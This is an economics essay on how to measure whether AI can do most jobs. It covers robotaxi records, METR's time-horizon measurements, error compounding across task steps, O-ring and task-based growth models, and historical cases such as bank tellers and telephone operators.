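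Neither is very convincing. The pandemic changed where accountants worked, but it did not test what happens when an economy gets a hundred times as much accounting with the same number of builders. The article concedes that office work may have been suitable for home all along, though it argues that a larger remote share would also make automation's effect large. Skilled labour is a poor stand-in for remote labour, because some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be in the room. Dingel and Neiman themselves expected "important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't, which suggests a low σ. Still, even a doubling over ten years would be an enormous change, since it means growth of more than 7 percent a year.

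### Robots on paid work in 2026

If AI could do the 37 percent of American jobs that people can do from home, it would still have to do 68 percent of the other jobs (43 of the remaining 63 percentage points) to reach 80 percent of all jobs. In a country where people can do only 10 percent of jobs from home, it would have to do 78 percent of the rest.

Driverless taxis already do some of this work for paying customers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in spring 2026 (Oh, *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September it operated in 15 American cities with around 4,000 vehicles (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulators' figures to put September's total in California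 at 1,528,823 driverless rides.

The cars seem to be safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the company's own data for 271.3 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are 95 percent less frequent. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used police data for the same streets, and the difference is too large for small flaws in the method to explain.

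A low crash rate doesn't show that the cars can handle everything a driver handles, including roadworks, which human drivers meet all the time. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and that the company stopped offering freeway rides in every market. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. But the regulator called such incursions recurring and mentioned similar ones in May, so the problem had lasted almost six months.

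The cars also depend on remote operators, who step in when a vehicle gets into difficulty, and on depot staff, who charge and maintain the fleet. In California, the cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which matters for any benchmark with a price condition. It would be fair to credit AI with most of the driving on mapped city streets, but not yet with the whole job of a taxi driver.

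Even if AI could operate vehicles as well as people do, this would add little to the share of jobs it could do. Operating vehicles or other mechanised equipment is very important in occupations that employ about 6 percent of American workers. If AI could do all of those jobs and every job that people can do from home, it could do at most 43 percent of jobs.

The rest would have to come from work such as packing boxes, cooking, fitting pipes and washing patients. A robot demonstration is weak evidence because the robot's maker chooses the objects, the room and which attempt to show, and a person may be steering the robot out of sight. Waymo's record is much stronger evidence because passengers choose the trips and the record includes failures. A similar record for a warehouse robot would show how many items it handles per hour when it has to take whatever arrives, how many it damages, and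 how many minutes of human help it needs per shift, alongside the same figures for human workers. Warehouses and factories should be easier for robots than homes because the owner can rearrange the building to suit the machine.

The Foresight Institute's *AI*, a blog post written some years before 2020, judged that no existing robot could come close to passing the full "Nilsson Test". It expected robots to be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that robots able to clean an ordinary suburban house completely still appeared to be years away. This is one author's judgement, not a test result, but it suggests that progress in homes has been slower than the Foresight Institute expected.

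### Benchmarks restricted to remote work

Some forecasters avoid the problem by leaving out physical work. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI discussed when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of "current fully remote jobs". Their discussion, *AI Timelines*, gives median estimates of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

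They disagreed mostly about how much existing methods would improve with more computing power. Kokotajlo expected that training AI mainly on short tasks, with a small amount of training on long ones, would be enough after a few years of tinkering. Cotra found this plausible, but she thought language models were still poor at learning new things from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She gave about a 25 percent chance that AI could replace the remote jobs within three or four years, before developers had used up the easy gains from spending more on computers. Erdil thought there was only an even chance that forecasts based on computing power captured most of what matters. If they had missed something important, he saw no other clear route to replacing those jobs, so he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

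They also disagreed about how to allow for unforeseen delays. Erdil would multiply the forecast time by some factor, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, and he thought the longer forecasts relied more on trends. Erdil has since moved towards the others. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives his median for full automation of remote work as about 20 years.

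None of these arguments concerns robots, so the restriction helped the three isolate their disagreement about software. But their medians still differed by a factor of ten, so uncertainty about robots can't be the main reason AI forecasts vary so much.

Restricting the benchmark to remote work makes it much easier to test, because an evaluator can send an AI the same files a remote worker would receive. The evaluator doesn't have to build a robot or risk injuring a patient with one.

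The boundary is still hard to draw. "Fully remote jobs" could mean jobs that people now do remotely or all jobs that they could do remotely, and the number of people working remotely changes. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 600 million job advertisements in five English-speaking countries and describes an enduring shift to remote work since the pandemic. It counts offers of at least one remote day a week, so it measures what employers allow rather than what is feasible. "Knowledge work" is vaguer still. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing a definition of AGI as AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, asked whether plumbing counts, since it takes a lot of knowledge as well as the ability to climb under a house.

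A benchmark restricted to remote jobs covers only a minority of the economy. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, 99 percent of the jobs that people can do from home is at most 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages, just short even of Mann's threshold of half the wage bill. Cotra's median of 2036 and Nilsson's of 2050 are therefore dates for very different events, and if Cotra's proved right, we would still learn little about Nilsson's.

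### Whether better software would bring the robots

One reply is that the gap would not last long. AI that could do nearly all remote jobs could do the work of the engineers who design robots and write their control software. Also, once one robot has learned a skill, its maker can copy that skill to all the others, as with other software.

In the 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster if it had AI engineers, but that this would hardly speed up its purchases of computing hardware. Cotra doubted that the first systems able to do an engineer's work would bring a tenfold gain, because companies would need time to reorganise around them. Robotics depends on hardware even more. Engineers can test many designs in simulation, but they also have to build prototypes and test them on wet floors and in cluttered kitchens, and adding programmers doesn't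 make those physical tests run any faster.

How much this matters depends on whether the benchmark measures feasibility or adoption. For Nilsson's question, a few working robots of each kind would show that AI can do the jobs, so the delay after remote work is automated would be mainly for design and testing. That delay might be short if the remaining problems are mostly in software, though the trouble with construction zones is a reason for caution. An economic transformation would also require factories to build the machines in very large numbers. Waymo reportedly wants to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, which will take vehicles, sensors, depots and staff as well as better driving software.

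## Why covering most tasks is not the same as doing the job

Even an AI that could attempt every task in a job, including the physical ones, might be unable to do the job. Errors accumulate over a long piece of work, and one badly done task can spoil the others.

Suppose a job consists of 20 steps that must all go right, and AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, AI completes the whole job 0.95²⁰ of the time, or 36 percent. To complete it 80 percent of the time, AI needs a success rate of about 98.9 percent per step, which means cutting its error rate from 5 percent to 1.1. The longer the job, the stricter the requirement:

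| Steps in the job | Whole job at 95% per step | At 99% per step | At 99.9% per step | Needed per step to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.8% |

People make mistakes too, so 80 percent is not always the right target. If workers get each step right 99 percent of the time, they complete 82 percent of 20-step jobs, while an AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes only 36 percent. An analyst who scored each step separately would see a gap of only four points.

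Assuming that steps fail independently can make the estimated share of completed assignments too low or too high. Suppose an AI gets 95 percent of steps right on assignments of 20 steps each. If it fails every step of one assignment in 20 and no steps of the others, it completes 95 percent of assignments. If it fails the same step in every assignment, it completes none.

Independence also fails when someone can catch and correct errors. Suppose a check after each step finds a fraction *d* of the errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry with the same odds of success. The chance of success per step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × 0.95, so a check that catches 82 percent of errors raises the chance of completing the 20-step job to 80 percent. Catching that share of errors is much easier than cutting the error rate on the first try to 1.1 percent. But a retry doesn't help if AI repeats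 its mistake, or if the first attempt has already sent a confidential file to the wrong client. AI is also not doing the whole job if a person does the checking.

### What METR's time horizons show about reliability

METR's tests provide some evidence on how reliability falls as work gets longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that the two figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore shortened the tasks GPT-5 could handle by a factor of about 5.5.

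That is a bigger drop than independent steps would produce. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes. The drop is probably bigger because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn which tasks the model reliably completes and safely give it those, but a job usually includes some of the other tasks too.

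METR publishes no horizon for 99 percent success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that without data at 95 or 99 percent, nobody knows whether the trend holds at the reliability most work needs. METR expects it does, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. If both double every four months and the 80 percent horizon is 5.5 times shorter, it trails the 50 percent horizon by about ten months. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of half a minute, which would trail the 50 percent horizon by almost three years. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that the wait for dependable performance could be long even if METR is right about the trend.

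The measurements are less precise for newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours. Its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, the longest that METR trusted its tasks to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's interval for a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

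*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. So models do catch some of their own errors, at least on METR's tasks. But Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few of those tasks punish a single mistake and none involves working with or against anyone else. A job in which mistakes have serious consequences could require far more reliability than these tests measure.

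METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knows the project works faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks are also tidy, and a program can score the results. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar rates of growth from very different starting levels.

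METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's researchers design tests as part of their daily work, so on this evidence AI could not yet do their jobs, however well it programs.

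Records from real work show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. By type of task, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If launching and monitoring succeed independently, an agent asked to do both would succeed 28 percent of the time.

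Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks 16 minutes long. That figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Google's data give about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured, since Naam says a programmer new to a project may need up to ten times as long as an expert in it. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which may be due to the messiness of real work.

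### Jobs whose tasks depend on each other

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when this would be true and when the job would employ fewer people instead. Much of his answer comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so doing one task very badly makes the whole product nearly worthless.

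Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. With time split equally, output is

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ.

If machines take over *k* of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes

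θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A worker with eight hours and four tasks might spend two hours on each. If machines do two of the tasks as well as the worker did, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others. The quality of both doubles, so output is four times as high. If the machines were only half as good as the worker had been, output would be the same as before. A firm might therefore gain from using AI on tasks that AI does worse than people, even though those tasks would not count towards Nilsson's benchmark.

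The model also implies that the last task is the hardest to take over. If machines do three of the four tasks, the worker puts all eight hours into the fourth and does it four times as well as before. To replace the worker without loss of output, a machine must match that higher quality. "As well as people" therefore becomes a stricter standard as AI takes over more of a job. An analyst who wants the standard to stay constant has to fix it at the quality people achieved in a reference year, for the same reason as with job weights.

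The size of these effects depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A radiologist who spends eight hours on a scan is unlikely to see four times as much as in two. Some jobs also lack the O-ring structure. If a support clerk answers one customer badly, the answers to other customers don't suffer. But many jobs resemble it to some degree, and for those the average coverage of tasks is a poor guide to whether AI can do the job. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on each other, exposure indices will overstate how many people machines displace, because they simply add up tasks.

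The order of the tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over a run of neighbouring steps as one block. Suppose a job has ten steps of 30 minutes each, AI can do eight of them, and a person needs 20 minutes per block to brief AI and check its work. If the two human steps come at the end, there is one block, and the person works for 80 minutes. If the human steps are the third and the seventh, there are three blocks, and the person works for two hours, even though AI still covers 80 percent of the steps. In data on AI use, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, and that it does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered.

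*Workflows and Automation* considers a different link, in which doing one task makes a worker better at another. A lawyer might keep reading documents that AI could summarise, because the reading prepares her for court. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more. Because of such links, a rising coverage score may have little visible effect for some time and a large one later.

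Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate the last task of a job than an earlier one. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm that still needs people for 19 other tasks saves little, while a firm with only this task left saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A reader replied that this would make job losses abrupt, since workers would become increasingly valuable until their last task was automated. If so, employment would give little warning that AI would soon be able to do the job.

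The number of people employed in a partly automated job depends on demand. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *g* and the price falls in proportion. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent), employment is multiplied by *g*^(ε − 1). If machines do 90 percent of the work and *g* is 10, the same AI capability cuts employment by 68 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 1 and more than triples it at 1.5.

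### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson show that the kind of task a machine takes over also matters. They compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that forty years ago seemed likely to disappear because much of the work followed explicit rules. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, and inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Computers took over many of these tasks. Accounting clerks' wages then rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their employment rose 175 percent.

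Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the expertise the remaining work requires. Software removed the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with problem-solving. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock-management systems took over the tracking and pricing that had needed training, leaving mostly counting and stocking. Many more people could do this, so employment grew and pay fell.

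Autor and Thompson's broader evidence covers 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each task description is. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. They also find that losing tasks independently tends to reduce both an occupation's pay and its number of jobs. Expertise is unlikely to fully explain what happened to inventory clerks, because online retail greatly increased demand for warehouse staff in the same period.

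Computerization changed how much these two occupations count towards a job-share benchmark, and the size of the change depends on whether the benchmark weights occupations by headcount or by total wages. The accounting clerks' headcount fell by almost a third, but their total wages fell by only about 5 percent (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95). The inventory clerks' headcount rose to 2.75 times its old level, and their total wages rose to about 2.4 times theirs.

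### Lift operators, bank tellers and telephone operators

Machines have rarely taken over an entire occupation. The economist James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. Some had shrunk or vanished because demand fell or a technology became obsolete, but he found only one that disappeared mainly because of automation, the lift operator. A lift operator's job consisted largely of one task, which fits Imas's argument about jobs with few tasks. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) reports a similar result for what machines are capable of doing. Machine learning could help with tasks in many of the 950 occupations studied, but it could not do every task in any of them. That assessment predates most of today's language models.

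Bessen's count is weaker evidence than it seems, because an occupation can keep its census title even if the number of people who hold it collapses or their work changes completely. The machines of those sixty years were also special-purpose. They did only some of an occupation's tasks, often because nobody could write down rules for the rest. Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI does not need such rules because it learns from examples. If AI can acquire the skills that protected workers from earlier machines, the census record is weak evidence about the next sixty years.

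Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines spread through the United States from the 1970s and took over much of the counter work. Bessen, whom Gans cites on this case, reported that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Those figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent, rather than the 35 percent it would have fallen with no new branches. Nationwide, the number of tellers rose slightly from 1980 to 2010. Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling bank products. Their numbers have dropped considerably since 2010, as customers have switched from visiting branches to banking on their phones.

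The delay between machines being able to do some of the work and employment falling was even longer for telephone operators. The first automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892 and could connect local calls without an operator, but the number of American operators did not peak until more than half a century later. Telephone companies replaced their equipment slowly, and the number of calls grew enormously. The machines also did only part of the job at first, and long-distance calls still went through an operator until callers could dial them themselves in the 1950s. An observer in 1930 would have badly underestimated the machines by looking at the number of operators, and overestimated how much of the job they could do by looking only at local calls.

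### How redrawn and new jobs change the count

The tellers kept their title while their work changed, but firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians. Once AI reads the images, a hospital might have one person consult with physicians and supervise the AI system, or assign those tasks to different specialists.

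The share of jobs AI can do can change when employers reorganise work, even if AI's abilities stay the same. Suppose ten radiologists each spend 60 percent of their time reading images, which AI can do, and 40 percent consulting, which it can't. AI can't do all of any radiologist's job, so the share of jobs it can do is 0 percent. If the hospital reorganises them into six full-time image readers and four full-time consultants, the share rises to 60 percent. If it then dismisses the six readers, the share returns to zero. AI can do 60 percent of the original work throughout.

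New occupations also change the list. *The Turing Trap* says that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. If so, a machine that could do every job on a list from 1940 could do only 40 percent of today's jobs. More recently, according to Autor and Thompson, American statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, social media managers before 2005 or data scientists before 2018.

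Economists often cite such figures to argue that people will always find new work. Whether this applies to AI depends on who does the new tasks. Earlier machines such as looms could not take up new occupations such as web design, but a general AI system might learn them as quickly as people do. In that case, new jobs would increase the number of jobs AI can do as well as the total. Autor and Thompson expect valuable new expertise to appear but doubt that it will come fast enough for those who lose their jobs, noting that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

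Some of the work left to people may be work that customers want a person to do. Parents may want a human teacher for a small child even if a machine performs as well on every measurable part of the job. Readers buy a memoir partly because its author lived through the events. A job-share benchmark should not treat all such cases alike. If clients in a blind trial find an AI therapist as helpful as a human one but choose the human when told which is which, AI has the ability and lacks only the clients' acceptance. AI cannot supply what memoir readers want at any level of skill, because a real person's experience is part of the product.

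Such preferences can also change. Push-button lifts existed for decades before operators disappeared, but passengers eventually got used to riding without them. Preferences for human care or human judgement may last longer, but treating them as permanent limits on AI means predicting what customers will want. Many of these jobs would need a person for only part of the work, such as meeting the client or signing the decision, and that part would then be the bottleneck task.

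### What employment figures can show about the benchmark

Employment can therefore rise after a machine becomes able to do most of a job, as it did for telephone operators, or fall while the machine still can't do the job, as it did for accounting clerks. This makes the current figures hard to interpret, including Anthropic's March 2026 finding that firms seemed to be hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, with no systematic rise in unemployment.

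One explanation is that AI can now do what beginners do, though it might still be unable to do the whole occupation, because experienced workers have other tasks. Another is that experienced workers use AI to finish their own work faster and need fewer juniors, which could happen even if AI can't do any job alone. Firms may also have stopped hiring because they expect better AI, or for unrelated reasons, such as having hired too many people earlier. Each of these would lower the same figure, but each implies something different about what AI can do.

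The lack of a wider rise in unemployment is just as ambiguous. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation and debugging and spends that time improving a tool she enjoys working on. Her pay and paid hours stay the same, so payroll records don't reflect that AI now does a large part of what she used to do. Wages can mislead too. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value their work less once a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, firms have to pay these workers more to make up for that loss, so wages would rise when a machine becomes able to do their work.

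Gans would add records of how workers spend their time before and after they adopt AI, and measures of the quality of the tasks they keep. Those records would help distinguish between the explanations for the fall in hiring, but they would still cover only firms that had adopted AI. The strongest evidence from employment that AI can do a job would be a firm that removed every person from that job, including those who check and correct the machine, and still delivered the same service at the same quality for a year or more.

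## What an automated share of 80 percent does to output

A task that machines can't do can limit output in a whole economy as well as in a single job. If machines did 80 percent of all the tasks in production, the other 20 percent might limit output to five times what people could produce alone, or might hardly limit it. Economists study this with task-based models, in which output combines many tasks. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks (the automated share), and people do the rest.

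Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In its simplest form, machines earn a share of income equal to β, and automation raises both that share and the rate of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that the twentieth-century United States does not fit this prediction, since growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable as automation continued. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already suggested that people may invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep β constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones add that having plenty of one task may do little to make up for a shortage of another.

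### From tasks to output

The elasticity of substitution (σ) describes how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. It is the percentage by which firms shift from one task to the other when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For car engines and wheels, σ is 0, because each car needs one engine and four wheels, and a factory that has run out of wheels can't use extra engines. When σ is between 0 and 1, more of one task helps make up for a shortage of another, but only up to a limit, which disappears once σ reaches 1.

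Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let *x*ᵢ be the amount of task *i*. Output is then

*Y* = (∫ *x*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This has the same form as Epoch AI's model of remote and in-person labour, with a whole range of tasks in place of two kinds of labour. Suppose that one worker supplies one unit of any task, and that one unit of machine services does the same for any task machines can do. Output follows in three steps:

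1. With no automation, *L* workers spread themselves evenly over all the tasks, and output is *L*.
2. When machines do a share β, firms spread *K* units of machine services over those tasks, which get *K*/β each. The workers move to the remaining tasks, which get *L*/(1 − β) each.
3. Putting these amounts into the formula gives the output of the partly automated economy.

*Y* = [β(*K*/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(*L*/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

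With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the expression simplifies to

*Y* = 1/(β²/*K* + (1 − β)²/*L*).

The second step works only if there are enough machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that *K*/*L* has to exceed β/(1 − β), which is 4 units of machine services per worker when β is 0.8. With fewer machines than that, firms leave some automatable tasks to people, and output is *K* + *L*. Further advances in what machines can do then add nothing to output until firms have more machines.

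### The ceiling with unlimited machines

Now let machine services become unlimited. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the machines' term in the formula shrinks to zero. Output relative to an economy with no automation then approaches

(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

At β = 0.8, this ceiling is 5 times the original output if tasks are needed in fixed proportions (σ = 0), about 10 times if σ is 0.3, 25 times if σ is 0.5 and 625 times if σ is 0.75. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and output grows for as long as people keep building machines.

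The 25-fold increase is the product of two fivefold gains. First, workers move into the fifth of tasks that aren't automated, so each of these tasks gets five times as much labour. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output rises only fivefold, because the scarcest task limits it. Second, if σ is 0.5, the unlimited supply of machine tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human ones, which raises output by another factor of five.

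If nobody moves to the remaining tasks, the first gain disappears. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate this case from the share of income *s* that the newly automated tasks earn beforehand. If machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

They apply this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. If AI took over all cognitive work, which they suppose accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5. Even for tasks that account for 80 percent of income, the same formula gives only a doubling of output if σ is 0.3 and a fivefold rise if σ is 0.5. Much of the effect of a high automated share therefore depends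 on what the displaced workers do next.

### Ten units of machine services per worker

No economy has unlimited machines. Suppose instead that there are ten units of machine services for each worker, which means that machines could do the work of ten people for every person employed. With β = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, output per worker is

1/(0.64/10 + 0.04/1) = 1/0.104 = 9.6,

which is 9.6 times the output without automation but less than half the ceiling of 25. If each factor earns what it adds to output, labour's share of income is the human term divided by the sum, 0.04/0.104, or 38 percent. Workers would do 20 percent of the tasks and receive nearly twice that share of income. Since the total has grown so much, the average wage would be about 3.7 times as high as before.

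Adding more machines changes the split in a way that may seem backwards:

| Machine services per worker | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 38% |
| 100 | 21.6 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 24.6 | 98% |

Machines do 80 percent of the tasks in every row, but as machines multiply, their output becomes so cheap that it makes up a shrinking share of spending. The human tasks are still scarce, so their price rises and most of the income goes to the people who do them. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow growth, including many services, expand. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

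At σ = 1, the case Zeira considered, there is no cost disease, and 80 percent of income goes to machines however many there are. Output is 10 times its original level with ten units per worker, 66 times with a hundred, and 414 times with a thousand. With ten units per worker, output is almost the same as at σ = 0.5, but the elasticity matters much more once machines are plentiful.

### How much the last tasks matter

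The ceiling rises steeply as machines take over the last tasks. The output figures in this table are multiples of output without automation, and all but the first column of ceilings assume σ = 0.5:

| Automated share | Ceiling, fixed proportions | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Output, 10 units per worker | Labour's share, 10 units per worker | Output, 1,000 units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 9.6 | 38% | 24.6 |
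| 90% | 10 | 100 | 11.0 | 11% | 92.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 11.0 | 9% | 926 |

With a thousand units of machine services per worker, raising the automated share from 80 to 99 percent increases output almost 38-fold. With ten units per worker, it increases output by only 14 percent. In that second case, once machines can do more than ten-elevenths of the tasks (about 91 percent), there are too few machines to do all the tasks they can do, and output stays at *K* + *L* = 11. So the last tasks hold an economy back only when it has plenty of machines for the other tasks.

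Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit production because nothing else can replace them. The ceiling columns support this, since 80 percent automation allows only a small fraction of the output that 99 percent would. But 80 percent automation could still raise output fivefold, even with fixed proportions.

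Mann sets the threshold for transformative AI at half of all jobs weighted by money, whereas Garfinkel would wait for near-complete automation. In the task model with σ = 0.5, automating half of all tasks raises output at most fourfold. That may well count as transformative, but nearly all of the possible gain comes from automating the rest. A fourfold rise spread over a century would also look like ordinary growth, so judging the threshold requires knowing how fast the change happens as well as the final level of output.

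Wages follow a different path from output. With ten units of machine services per worker and σ = 0.5, the average wage peaks at about 4.7 times its original level when machines can do 70 percent of tasks. At 80 percent it has fallen to 3.7 times, although output is still rising. It falls to 1.2 times at 90 percent and returns to its original level at about 91 percent. Korinek and Suh prove that wages rise and then fall in this way whenever the supply of machines is fixed. Automation at first makes workers more valuable because they have cheap machine output to work with, but eventually too many workers compete for too few tasks. Building more machines can postpone the fall, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

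Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks. Private business would have missed at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023, because better machines for a fixed set of tasks soon push output to its ceiling. The estimate assumes σ = 0.3, and it falls to 57 percent with σ = 0.1. It also depends on a rough count of automated tasks, for which Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT.

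### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

Nobody has directly measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. Most of the evidence concerns how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of capital–labour substitution as upper bounds on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of what machines already make and also hand over tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, but σ in the task model covers only the first, so it should be lower, which is why they use 0.3. The argument is reasonable but leaves output very uncertain. At β = 0.8, the ceiling is about 10 if σ is 0.3 and about 214 if σ is 0.7.

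The share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously throughout. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown as computing became cheaper and more plentiful. Computers also took over new tasks, which should have pushed their share up, so the fall is decent evidence that σ is below 1 for computing. It doesn't give a precise value for σ, and AI that could do most tasks might behave differently from software that does a few.

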